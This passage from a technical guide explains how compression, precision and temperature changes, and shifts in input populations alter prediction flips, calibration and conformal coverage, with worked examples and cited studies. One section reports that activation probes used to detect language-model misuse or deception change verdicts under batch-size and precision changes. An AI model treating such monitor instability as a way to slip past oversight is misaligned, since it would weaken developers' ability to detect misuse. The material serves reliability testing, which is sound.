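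The ratio of flips to total variation has been observed near one, but a change of temperature breaks this pattern. In the belt example, total variation was 0.20 and the prediction stayed the same. Real changes to a model can also break it. When Khan and Tiwari deleted Laya's top eight layers, total variation averaged 0.61 but only 2.4% of predictions changed. When they rounded its weights, the median was 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, close to Felicio's figure.

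Felicio's explanation applies only when a change moves the logits much as random noise would. Deleting Laya's top layers instead lowered nearly all its confidences and mostly left the top option unchanged. Layer removal did not have this effect in Felicio's language models, where it produced flip rates within about 6% of those from other methods at the same divergence. A team therefore can't tell from the name of a compression method alone whether the conversion will work.

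A flip count also doesn't measure whether the flips raise or lower accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B, a small language model, on math word problems. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 and nearly the same flip rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. A team that replaced its accuracy check with a distance metric would have treated the two copies as equivalent.

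### Flips and calibration can change separately

Khan and Tiwari also measured Laya's calibration, using 1,494 items in nine sets. Language models wrote both the items and the labels, so the accuracies below are agreement with those labels. Some of the results were:

| Change to Laya | Accuracy | Flips | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (32-bit weights) | 87.3% | – | 5.8% |
| 8-bit rounding | 87.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
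| 4-bit rounding, one scale per 32 weights | 85.8% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| 4-bit rounding, one scale per weight matrix | 25.3% | 75.6% | 3.5% |
| Top 4 of 28 layers deleted | 87.5% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Top 6 deleted | 87.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% |
| Top 8 deleted | 86.9% | 2.4% | 55.5% |
| Top 10 deleted | 85.5% | 5.1% | 59.5% |
| Top 14 deleted | 43.3% | 56.1% | 20.1% |

Deleting eight layers lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points but raised the ECE by almost 50 points, because the model became underconfident. With ten layers deleted, mean confidence was 26.1%, which is 59.4 points below accuracy. That gap accounts for nearly all of the 59.5% ECE.

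A confidence threshold left unchanged after the deletion of ten layers would no longer have worked. If a system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.80 and sent the rest to a person, it would have accepted at least 61% of the original model's answers, because their mean confidence was 92.3%. After the deletion, the mean was so low that the system could have accepted at most 33%.

Rounding had almost the opposite effect. The finer 4-bit version flipped slightly more predictions than deleting ten layers did and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, but the change in ECE was within sampling error. The coarser 4-bit version ruined the model's accuracy but improved its ECE, because confidence fell too. Monitoring ECE would have missed both problems, while monitoring accuracy would have revealed the second immediately.

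Recalibration removed most of the calibration error caused by deleting layers. Khan and Tiwari fitted an increasing function that maps confidence to observed accuracy. It reduced the ECE from 52.0% to 0.9% with seven layers deleted, from 59.5% to 1.6% with ten deleted, and from 5.8% to 2.2% for the original model. They fitted the function on four fifths of the test items and applied it to the rest, so a team that fits it on older data may do less well.

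A single temperature was nearly as good. With six layers deleted, it reduced the ECE to 2.8% when fitted with labels and 3.6% without them. But on a set of questions whose options had not appeared in training, the ECE was still 14.8% with the labelled fit and 7.1% with the unlabelled one. A temperature also cannot reorder the options, so it does not undo any of the flips.

These results come from one architecture and synthetic data. Khan and Tiwari also tested a similar model built on a different encoder. Deleting its top six layers changed 21.4% of its predictions, compared with 3.7% of Laya's on the same mix of synthetic and public questions.

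#### Medical images

A segmentation model classifies every pixel of an image, for example as prostate or background. The usual quality measure is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region with the true one and equals 1 when they match exactly. Like top-1 accuracy, the Dice score depends only on the predicted labels.

Kumar and colleagues rounded such models to 4 bits. For one model on prostate MRI scans, Dice barely changed, from 0.886 to 0.881, and ECE rose from 0.103 to 0.114. The map of pixel uncertainty changed much more. Its rank correlation with the original model's map was 0.32, where 1 means the maps rank the pixels identically. On CT scans of lung infections, the same kind of rounding reduced Dice from 0.785 to 0.651 and raised ECE from 0.206 to 0.365, so checking Dice alone would have been enough to reject that model. Rounding to 8 bits left Dice and ECE almost unchanged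 on both datasets and kept the correlation above 0.92.

Clinicians need an uncertainty map to help them find errors, and 4-bit rounding barely changed how well the map did this, despite the correlation of 0.32. In the original prostate model, a misclassified pixel had a higher uncertainty than a correct one about 58.8% of the time, where chance is 50%, so the map was a weak guide even before compression. After rounding, the figure was 58.5%. A large difference from the original model is a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to show that the new model is less useful.

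Kumar and colleagues also propose avoiding the problem by lowering the precision of one layer at a time and keeping each change only if the whole model stays within set limits on Dice, ECE, the correlation between uncertainty maps, and how well uncertainty separates reliable predictions from errors. On the prostate scans, this method made the model 7.3 times smaller without reducing the Dice score, and the correlation between uncertainty maps was 0.97.

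### Changes to how the model runs

A prediction can change even when the trained weights do not. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order depends partly on how many inputs the server processes together. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers, kept the 158 that clearly beat chance, and ran each one on the same texts in different serving configurations.

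At full 32-bit precision, changing the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and no probability moved by as much as 0.00001. In bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, it shifted the probability of a single prediction by up to 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mainly where the top two classes were close.

Padding flipped more labels than any other setting, and rounding was not the cause. A server pads short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. Changing that length flipped about one label in five for classifiers built on GPT-2, which were padded on the left, and none for those built on BERT, which were padded on the right. The GPT-2 classifiers had learned a separate vector for each position, counting from the left edge of the padded text. A text of 10 tokens occupies positions 6 to 15 when the padded length is 16, and positions 22 to 31 when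 it is 32. The model therefore receives a different input, and its label can change even when the margin between the top two classes is wide.

Numbering the real tokens from zero removed these flips, as long as training used the same rule. Using this numbering only at serving time reduced accuracy.

Kasa and colleagues also tested moving classifiers from full precision on a graphics processor to 8-bit arithmetic on an ordinary processor, a change companies often make in one step. Standard BERT classifiers changed about 0.3% of their labels. Fully generative classifiers, which choose the class that makes the text most likely, changed 5.6% on average and 39% in the worst case. The main results report flips and score changes but not changes in accuracy. Accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate, so the average BERT classifier lost at most about 0.3 points, while the average generative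 classifier could have lost up to 5.6.

When Khan and Tiwari ran Laya in a standard 8-bit mode on an ordinary processor, 30.1% of its predictions changed, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 67.5%, and ECE rose by 5.0 points. Nearly all the damage came from one type of layer. Keeping that type at full precision reduced the share of changed predictions to 2.9% and brought accuracy back to 86.9%.

This 8-bit mode can also change a text's label depending on which other texts are in the batch, because it sets its rounding scale from the whole batch. Kasa and colleagues found that, in batches of 256, this affected up to about 3.7% of the labels from their fully generative classifiers. A fixed scale prevents it.

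#### Monitors inside a language model

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) studied activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal values. Developers use them to detect misuse or deception, among other things. Khatri trained 768 probes on three language models to judge the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam, then varied the batch size and numerical precision.

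When the probes read the end of the prompt, accuracy differed between runs by an average of 0.04 points, and 0.08% of verdicts changed. When they read the twentieth token the language model generated, accuracy differed by 0.31 points, and 2.76% of verdicts changed.

Most of these flips began in the language model, where rounding occasionally changed a generated token and therefore the text that followed. In bf16, two runs with different batch sizes had diverged by the twentieth token on 25% of the inputs. Where the generated tokens had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where they had not. Making the probe more robust would therefore have helped very little. At full precision, changing the batch size affected neither the generated tokens nor the verdicts.

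The flips were also nearly balanced, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and the probes' ability to rank positive examples above negative ones hardly changed. The stable accuracy was a fair summary for a team that cares only about the total number of false alarms and misses, but not for a team that has to explain why the same message raised an alarm one day and not the next.

### When calibration survives

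Compression does not always harm calibration. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024) pruned CIFAR-10 image networks by up to 70%. Removing individual weights lowered the expected calibration error at every pruning level they tried. Removing whole filters or channels left the error similar or lower up to a pruning level of 40–50%, and not much higher beyond that. They also describe pruning's effect on accuracy as positive.

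Mitra and colleagues trained each pruned network for another 40 passes over the data, which let the remaining weights adjust. This is the most obvious difference from Laya, since the deletions in the table above had no such retraining. The unpruned baseline did not get the additional training either, so some of the improvement may come from the training rather than the pruning. Mitra and colleagues also compared accuracy and ECE without counting flips, so many individual predictions may have changed.

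Khan and Tiwari did count flips after retraining. They deleted twelve of Laya's layers and trained the shortened model for two passes to imitate the original. This retraining reduced flips from 44% to 9% on familiar items, but only from 62% to 45% on the public benchmark questions. Retraining can therefore make a compressed model look almost the same as the original on the data a team happens to test.

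The evidence on language models is mixed. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) quantized eight models to 4 bits and tested them on nine benchmarks. Depending on the method, ECE was worse than at full precision in 58–67% of the combinations of model and benchmark, and accuracy was worse in 76–85%. These percentages count small and large declines equally. Even so, accuracy got worse more often than ECE did, which doesn't fit the idea that quantization typically preserves accuracy and damages calibration.

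#### What separates the cases

Flips depend largely on the margin between the top two classes. As shown earlier, a prediction is safe if its margin is at least twice the largest change in any score. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) compares the same families of models on classification and on search, where the model finds the best match in a collection. With 4-bit weights, the top result changed for 3–6% of inputs in classification and 33–46% of queries in search. Rounding changed the scores by similar amounts in both tasks, but the margins were smaller in search. This is because training a classifier pushes the right class above every other class, while training a search model compares the right item with only a sample of the alternatives.

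Lower-ranked classes are much more likely to change than the top one. In classifiers whose accuracy survived quantization, Zhou and colleagues found that the five highest-scoring classes were still the same five for only 28–47% of inputs. A product that shows users five suggestions could change noticeably while top-1 accuracy stays the same.

Margins also explain why Laya did so much worse on the public benchmarks. The median gap between its top two log-probabilities was 5.7 on familiar items and 0.7 on the public questions. Almost any compression method will therefore look safe when tested on familiar data that the model classifies confidently.

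Calibration depends more on whether the scores move in the same direction. In Felicio's measurements, where the top two tokens were close, compression narrowed the margin between them about as often as it widened it. Such changes can flip close predictions while barely changing average confidence, which fits Laya's results for fine 4-bit rounding. Deleting Laya's top layers lowered confidence on nearly all inputs, which changed the ECE substantially but had little effect on the predictions.

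The severity of the change also matters, but the damage can increase suddenly. Laya's ECE was 6.1% with four layers deleted and 39.1% with six. The number of bits alone is also a poor guide, since the two 4-bit versions in the table had accuracies of 85.8% and 25.3%. A result from another model, or from a milder version of the same change, can't replace a direct test.

### Comparing two versions on the same inputs

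The direct test is to run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare them one by one. It has four steps:

1. Collect recent labelled inputs from the deployed system, including the difficult ones. Switching Laya to bf16 changed 0.2% of its predictions on familiar items and 2.2% on the public questions.
2. Run the old version again with a different batch size and input order, to see how many flips occur when nothing has changed on purpose. Khan and Tiwari found none in 2,294 items. They cite a study of two other models in which changes of software, restarts and batching altered up to 0.92% of decisions.
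3. Run the new version in the exact serving configuration that it will use, and save all the scores as well as the predicted class.
4. Tabulate accuracy, the flips in each direction, mean confidence and ECE, using the same bins for both versions.

For 1,000 parts from the belt, the table might look like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Right to wrong | – | 50 |
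| Wrong to right | – | 50 |
| Wrong to a different wrong class | – | 12 |
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The new version changes 11.2% of predictions and is underconfident by 13 points. That gap equals the ECE, so no bin is overconfident, and a new temperature would probably fix most of the underconfidence. It would not reverse the 112 changed predictions, so the team should also check which classes they affect.

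Using the same inputs also makes the accuracy comparison more precise. The standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately:

√(right to wrong + wrong to right) / n

In this example, the standard error of the accuracy change is √100 / 1,000, or one percentage point, so the true change is probably within two points of zero. If each version had been tested on a separate sample of 1,000 parts, the margin would have been about 3.2 points. With five flips in each direction, the paired margin would shrink to about 0.6 points. If no input flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 inputs.

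A team can count flips and compare mean confidence without labels, on as much live traffic as it can run through both versions. To estimate the change in accuracy, it only has to label the inputs on which the two versions disagree, because on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. In the example, that means labelling 112 parts instead of 1,000. Estimating accuracy itself or the ECE still requires labels for a sample of all the inputs.

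If the system uses a frozen threshold, the table needs another row for the number of inputs that crossed it in each direction.

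## Checking prediction sets after a change of precision or temperature

Prediction sets need their own check after a serving change, because a frozen threshold can lose coverage without any change in accuracy. Doula and Mühlhäuser measured this loss in language models. They ran each of eight small models, with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters, in 12 serving configurations that combined three precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit nf4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). The trained model, the prompts and the questions stayed the same.

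For each configuration, they computed a conformal threshold targeting 90% coverage on 2,500 to 8,000 labelled examples and tested it on 5,000 to 50,000 others. The nonconformity score was one minus the softmax score of the label, as in the basic method described earlier. They call calibration matched if the threshold comes from the configuration in use, and mismatched if it comes from one of the other 11.

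They used four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has exam questions with up to ten options, and CommonsenseQA has everyday questions with five. DBpedia-14 sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, and MobileActions tests whether a model picks the right phone function for a request. The table gives averages over the eight models when the model in use runs at nf4 and a temperature of 0.5:

| Benchmark | Coverage, matched | Coverage, mismatched (average) | Coverage, mismatched (worst) | Labels per set, matched | Labels per set, mismatched (average) |
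|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The "worst" column is the lowest of the 11 mismatched results for each model, averaged over models. The lowest single result on MMLU-Pro was 44.3%, less than half the target. The sets also shrank from 7.1 options to 4.0, so a team that watched only set size might have concluded the model had become more certain.

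All eight models lost coverage on MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. On DBpedia-14, the average does not show how the models differed. With mismatched thresholds, coverage averaged 79.5% for Qwen2.5-3B but rose from 90.8% to 94.6% for the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

The direction of these changes fits the rule from the three-class example. Most of the mismatched thresholds came from higher temperatures, so using them at 0.5 amounts to sharpening the scores after calibration. Sharpening tends to lower coverage when accuracy is below the target and raise it when accuracy is above the target. The MobileActions results at other targets show the same pattern. With mismatched thresholds, average coverage was 2.8 points below a 95% target and 0.3 below a 90% target, but about 5 points above an 80% target and 11 above a 70% target.

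How much coverage is lost depends on the nonconformity score. APS adds up the softmax scores of a label and every label ranked above it. With APS, average coverage on MMLU-Pro fell from 97.1% to 72.8%. RAPS adds a small penalty for labels further down the ranking, and with it coverage fell only from 95.5% to 87.6%. The penalty doesn't depend on temperature, which probably explains some of the stability. However, the matched RAPS sets already contained an average of 8.5 options out of about 9.5, so they ruled out only about one.

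### What happened to accuracy

The threshold applied to the deployed model's scores does not change its answers, so its accuracy was identical in the matched and mismatched columns above. No accuracy check on the model could have shown whether a threshold was good or bad.

A team that changes its configuration will usually compare accuracy before and after the change. Doula and Mühlhäuser report coverage and set sizes but not accuracy by configuration, so we can only infer that accuracy stayed flat across them.

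The inference is safe if only the temperature changes and every candidate label is a single token, such as an option letter, because temperature then cannot reorder the candidates.

Labels of several tokens are different because the audit applies the temperature to each token, then scores each label by the average log-probability of its tokens. The probabilities of later tokens depend on the tokens before them, so each label has its own softmax totals, and a change of temperature affects these totals differently from label to label.

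Suppose a language model chooses between "cracked", which is one token, and "scratched", which is two ("scratch" and "ed"). The first token is "cracked" with probability 0.5, "scratch" with probability 0.4 and a third token with probability 0.1. After "scratch", the next token is "ed" with probability 0.6 and one other token with probability 0.4. If each label is scored by its average log-probability, which ranks labels the same way as the geometric mean of their token probabilities, "scratched" has a geometric mean of √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.490 and the model predicts "cracked", which has 0.5. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of "cracked" and "scratch" become 0.427 and 0.382, and the probability of "ed" becomes 0.551. The geometric means are then 0.427 for "cracked" and 0.459 for "scratched", so the prediction changes to "scratched".

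This matters for DBpedia-14, where topics such as "educational institution" need several tokens, and probably for the function names in MobileActions. It is unclear from the description of the audit whether the models scored letters or full answers on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. If they scored letters, temperature had no effect on accuracy there. A change of precision can flip answers on any of the four benchmarks, so it isn't safe to assume that accuracy will stay the same when the precision changes.

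For some models, the published figures are enough to put a lower limit on accuracy. If a set has exactly one label, that label is the top class, so when the set covers the true label the prediction is correct. At least as many sets are non-empty as contain the true label, so the share of sets with two or more labels is at most the average set size minus coverage. Subtracting that share from coverage gives:

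accuracy ≥ 2 × coverage − average set size

This is useful only when most sets have one label, as they do for Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14. At nf4, one of the audit's methods gave this model 95.9% coverage with 0.980 labels per set, averaged over the four temperatures. The model's average accuracy was therefore at least about 94%.

The same model lost the most coverage in the audit. Its coverage with the worst mismatched threshold averaged 22.0% over the four temperatures. Coverage was 88.1% at a temperature of 0.5, which accounts for the whole average, so the worst threshold at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 must have given almost zero coverage, with nearly every set empty. The three-class example had the same outcome when a threshold set on sharp scores was applied to flatter ones, but this was a real model, and it still classified about 94% of entries correctly.

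### Separating temperature from precision

Doula and Mühlhäuser tried to separate the two effects. With the temperature in use fixed at 0.5, they averaged over the three precisions. On MMLU-Pro, average coverage with mismatched thresholds was 64.8%, almost the same as the 63.9% for nf4 alone. When they instead fixed the precision in use at nf4 and averaged over the four temperatures, coverage was 84.2%. They conclude that a change in either temperature or precision is enough to cause losses.

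These averages are weak evidence of how much coverage a team would lose by changing only the precision. In both comparisons, the mismatched thresholds came from all the other configurations, so for a model running at a temperature of 0.5, nine of the 11 thresholds had been set at a different temperature. The first comparison shows only that the loss is about equally large whichever precision the model uses.

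For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro, the largest of the 12 thresholds was the one for nf4 at a temperature of 0.5. The published averages imply that this threshold gave about 93% coverage at the other two precisions and the same temperature, compared with 90% for matched thresholds. On DBpedia-14 the figure was about 94%. A change of precision alone therefore raised coverage by three or four points, while the worst mismatch for the same model on MMLU-Pro lowered it by 38 points. Keeping the old threshold when moving from a higher precision to nf4 would lower coverage.

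Temperature matters much more. Coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2% over the four temperatures but was 63.9% at 0.5, which implies about 91% at the other three. Almost all of the average loss in coverage therefore occurred at 0.5, the lowest temperature. Even at the higher temperatures, the worst threshold gave only about 79% coverage.

Average coverage can also look right when the sets are not. At nf4, mismatched thresholds gave Gemma-2-2B an average coverage of 90.7% on DBpedia-14 across the four temperatures, about the same as matched thresholds. But the average set had 7.1 labels instead of 3.5, because some thresholds were much too loose and others too strict.

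The practical risk depends on which changes a team makes. A fourfold range of temperatures is wide, and a team that only moves from 16-bit to 8-bit weights should not expect to lose 26 points.

### Thresholds for an unknown configuration

A team that controls its own server can keep one threshold for each configuration and use the right one. This is harder if the scores come from a provider that may change the precision or temperature without notice. Doula and Mühlhäuser test three ways of setting a threshold when the configuration is unknown.

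The simplest approach is to pool calibration examples from all 12 configurations and compute one threshold. This guarantees 90% coverage on average if the configurations occur in the same proportions in use as in the pool, but it doesn't guarantee 90% for any particular configuration. On MMLU-Pro, pooled thresholds gave about 90% coverage averaged over the four temperatures at nf4, but only 68.6% at a temperature of 0.5.

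The second method computes a threshold for every configuration and always uses the largest. Raising a threshold can only add labels to a set, so coverage is at least 90% in each of the 12 configurations separately. The guarantee doesn't extend to configurations outside the list, such as a temperature of 0.3.

The third method tries to work out which configuration produced the scores:

1. Split the calibration data in half. On the first half, compute a threshold for each configuration with a stricter target of 95%.
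2. For each example in the second half, apply all 12 thresholds and record the 12 resulting set sizes. Train a simple classifier on part of this half to predict the configuration from those sizes.
3. Use the rest of the second half to turn the classifier's output into a conformal set of plausible configurations, which should include the true one 95% of the time.
4. For a new input, use the largest threshold among the plausible configurations. If there are none, use the largest of all 12.

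This method can miss the true label because the right configuration isn't on the plausible list, or because that configuration's own prediction set misses the label. Each failure has a probability of at most 5%, so coverage is at least 90%. This guarantee again holds on average over a stable mix of configurations. In tests on CommonsenseQA with the configuration fixed at nf4 precision and temperature 0.5, the plausible list for Gemma-2-2B contained the right configuration for only 87.8% of inputs. Coverage was still 97.3% because the thresholds were cautious.

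Both cautious methods restored coverage to about 90% or more in nearly every case, but added labels to the sets. The table gives the average number of labels per set at nf4, first with the temperature fixed at 0.5 and then averaged over all four temperatures. Matched thresholds gave the same rounded averages in both settings.

| Benchmark | Matched | Largest threshold, 0.5 | Two-stage, 0.5 | Largest threshold, all four | Two-stage, all four |
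|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| DBpedia-14 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| MobileActions | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

At a temperature of 0.5, using the largest threshold enlarges the prediction sets very little, because it is usually close to the threshold required at that temperature. At other temperatures it is much too loose. Averaged over all four temperatures, the sets on CommonsenseQA contained 3.8 of the five options, nearly twice as many as necessary.

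At temperature 0.5, the two-stage method gives larger sets than using the largest threshold, because its 95% first-step target raises every threshold. Over all four temperatures, it gave smaller sets on DBpedia-14 and MobileActions, where ruling out some configurations removed more labels than the stricter target added. On MMLU-Pro, both methods' sets included nearly every option.

### When an old threshold is nearly good enough

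Small changes to the scores can only do limited damage to coverage. Suppose rounding raises no true label's nonconformity score by more than ε. Only labels whose scores were within ε below the threshold q can then drop out of their sets. If F is the cumulative distribution of the original true-label scores and f is the highest value of their density, then:

coverage loss ≤ F(q) − F(q − ε) ≤ f · ε

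For example, suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and their density never exceeds 2. Rounding to 8 bits leaves 255 steps, so no score moves by more than half a step, or about 0.002, and coverage falls by at most 0.4 percentage points. With 4 bits, which leave 15 steps, the limit is 6.7 points.

Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets*, prove a bound of this kind for a system in which several sites hold private documents. Each site scores the candidate answers, rounds its scores and sends them to a central hub, which averages them. Before rounding, each site adds a random offset that the hub later subtracts. This makes the rounding errors zero on average, so they partly cancel. For a fixed density limit, the bound on lost coverage is proportional to:

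1 / (√K · (2ᵇ − 1))

Here K is the number of sites and b is the number of bits per score. Quadrupling the number of sites halves the bound, and each extra bit slightly more than halves it. If the hub instead recomputes the threshold on rounded scores, the full coverage guarantee holds and rounding affects only the size of the sets. In the paper's experiments with Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 models, sending 8-bit scores kept coverage within 0.3 percentage points of its full-precision value.

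The bound needs a limit on the density, so it is of little use when many scores cluster on a few values, as in the three-class example. It also applies only to rounding the finished scores, which is much milder than rounding a model's weights. A team that rounds weights doesn't know in advance how far any score will move, and in the earlier tests of text classifiers, reduced precision could shift a single probability by more than 50 points. The team would have to measure the movement near its threshold by running both versions on labelled examples, and it could use those examples to compute a new threshold instead.

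Dubey and Huo also bound the coverage lost when a team retrains the model that computes the scores but keeps the threshold. The bound depends on the new model's excess log-loss, which measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones, and not on its accuracy. For small errors, the bound grows with the square root of the excess log-loss.

### What a new threshold does not restore

Recomputing the threshold restores the guarantee, but the system may become less useful because its prediction sets are larger. In the audit, Qwen2.5-3B at a temperature of 0.5 had matched coverage of about 90% on DBpedia-14 at every precision. Its sets averaged 1.66 labels at nf4, compared with about 1.13 at the two higher precisions.

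Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They studied systems that answer a question only when the model is confident enough. Their own method sets separate thresholds for different groups of questions, but their quantization results are for standard conformal risk control, which sets a single threshold for all questions. The standard method uses labelled examples to choose the loosest confidence threshold for which an upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered questions is at most 10%. The limit has a nominal confidence of 95%. They applied the standard method to three models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, and computed a new threshold at each precision. These are the results for 16-bit and 4-bit weights:

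| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Share answered | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.4% → 84.6% | 84.9% → 75.6% | 7.0% → 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% → 79.3% | 69.5% → 61.8% | 6.7% → 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.7% → 74.1% | 29.4% → 5.8% | 5.4% → 2.5% |

The average error rate stayed below 10% for every model and precision, and accuracy fell by about three or four points. But for Gemma, the share of questions answered fell by four fifths, so a service built on it would have sent 94% of questions to a person instead of 71%. This change can't be seen in the accuracy figure or the error rate among answered questions, so a team should also track how many inputs its system handles.

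Salem and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 random splits of the questions. The observed error rate exceeded 10% in 8–15% of the splits, compared with the guarantee's nominal 5%. This also happened at 16 bits, so quantization was not the main cause. They attribute it to the small calibration sets of about 586 questions. The test halves were equally small, so some of these excesses were probably chance variation in the measured error rate.

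They recommend a new threshold after every change of precision, but they did not test what happens if a team keeps the old one. They ran that test only for a change of prompt, using Qwen3-4B. When a new prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the error rate under the old threshold was 20.3%, twice the limit. A new threshold lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. When the new prompt was just more formal, the error rate was 7.8% and the share answered was 90.0% under either threshold.

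## Checking calibration and coverage when the inputs or the population change

The inputs can change even when a team leaves the model and its serving configuration alone. A lens gets dirty, a hospital admits older patients, or a disease becomes rarer. These changes can also damage calibration and coverage, and a team that monitors accuracy needs to know whether the damage would show up there.

In some published results, accuracy or a related measure stayed nearly flat while calibration got worse. In others, accuracy fell but calibration worsened proportionally more, and in the rest both got much worse. Only the results with flat accuracy are direct evidence against relying on it. Where both got much worse, a team with recent labels would have seen the problem on an accuracy chart.

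### Two early results

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports an early large comparison. It tested image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. As the corruption got stronger, accuracy fell and ECE rose. An accuracy chart would have shown a problem, but not how much less reliable the predicted probabilities had become. On rotated or shifted images of handwritten digits, several methods of estimating uncertainty lost accuracy at similar rates but had clearly different Brier scores.

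*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study in which Davis and colleagues (2017) built several models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury in hospital. They built the models from 2003 records at US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. Over that period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk.

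The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases above a cut-off (the sensitivity) against the share of negative cases above it, for every possible cut-off. The area equals the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, counting ties as half, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 91% figure for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX was an AUROC of 0.91. Medical papers also call the AUROC the c-statistic and call the ability it measures discrimination.

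The kidney-injury models had AUROCs of about 0.75 throughout. A stable AUROC does not guarantee stable accuracy, but top-1 accuracy probably showed no decline either. A model that never predicted kidney injury would have been right for 92.3% of patients at the start and 93.8% at the end. With an outcome this rare, few patients have a predicted risk above 50%, so the real models' accuracy was probably close to those figures.

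The same problem affected EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the predicted risk had risen from 1.4 times the death rate to 2.7 times, with a prediction of 7.6% and a death rate of 2.8%. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 95.9% accurate in 2001 and 97.2% accurate in 2011.

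A more recent example is a random forest that predicts which thyroid cancers will stop responding to radioactive iodine. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports that the model's AUROC was close to 0.90 on patients from outside the group used to build it. But only 61 cases occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied. Its calibration slope was 0.30, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means the predicted risks are too extreme.

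### How a change in class frequency affects calibration

A change in how common each class is can leave the ranking intact and make the probabilities wrong. Suppose that a simpler classifier on the belt only separates cracked parts from sound ones, and gives each part a crack score of either 0.8 or 0.2. It gives 0.8 to 80% of the cracked parts and 0.2 to 80% of the sound ones. Half the parts in the team's test data are cracked, but only 10% of the parts on the belt are. Cracked parts and sound parts each look the same as before, so this is label shift. Out of 1,000 parts:

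| | Half the parts cracked | 10% of parts cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with a crack score of 0.8 | 500 | 260 |
| Share of those that are cracked | 80% | 31% |
| Parts with a crack score of 0.2 | 500 | 740 |
| Share of those that are cracked | 20% | 2.7% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A score of 0.8 now means a 31% chance of a crack, although accuracy, AUROC and ECE have not changed. ECE is zero in both columns because every prediction has a confidence of 0.8 and 80% of the predictions are correct. The "cracked" predictions are badly overconfident and the "sound" ones are underconfident, but these errors cancel because they fall in the same bin. The team would have to check calibration separately for each class to see the problem.

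The error matters if the factory acts on the probabilities. With the earlier costs of 20 for a missed crack and 1 for an inspection, it should inspect any part with a crack probability above 5%. Both scores are above 5%, so if the factory took them at face value, it would inspect all 1,000 parts at a cost of 1,000. With the correct probabilities, it would inspect only the 260 parts that scored 0.8. The total cost would be 660, with 260 for inspections and 400 for the 20 missed cracks.

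If the team knows the new class frequencies, it can correct the scores with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds)

A crack score of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. The odds of a crack before seeing the photograph fell from 1 to 1/9, so the new odds are 4/9, a probability of 31%. The same rule shows how much of the drift in the kidney-injury models the falling incidence could explain. If nothing else had changed, a patient whose risk was correctly predicted as 20% in 2003 would later have had a risk of about 16.5%. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives an example in the other direction, where a model moves from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate to one with a 20% rate and underestimates the risk. Under pure label shift, a patient with a score of 50% would have a true risk of 69%.

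Accuracy stayed exactly flat on the belt because the classifier was equally accurate on both classes. In general, label shift changes the class frequencies πₖ but not the accuracy aₖ within each class, so:

accuracy = Σₖ πₖ · aₖ

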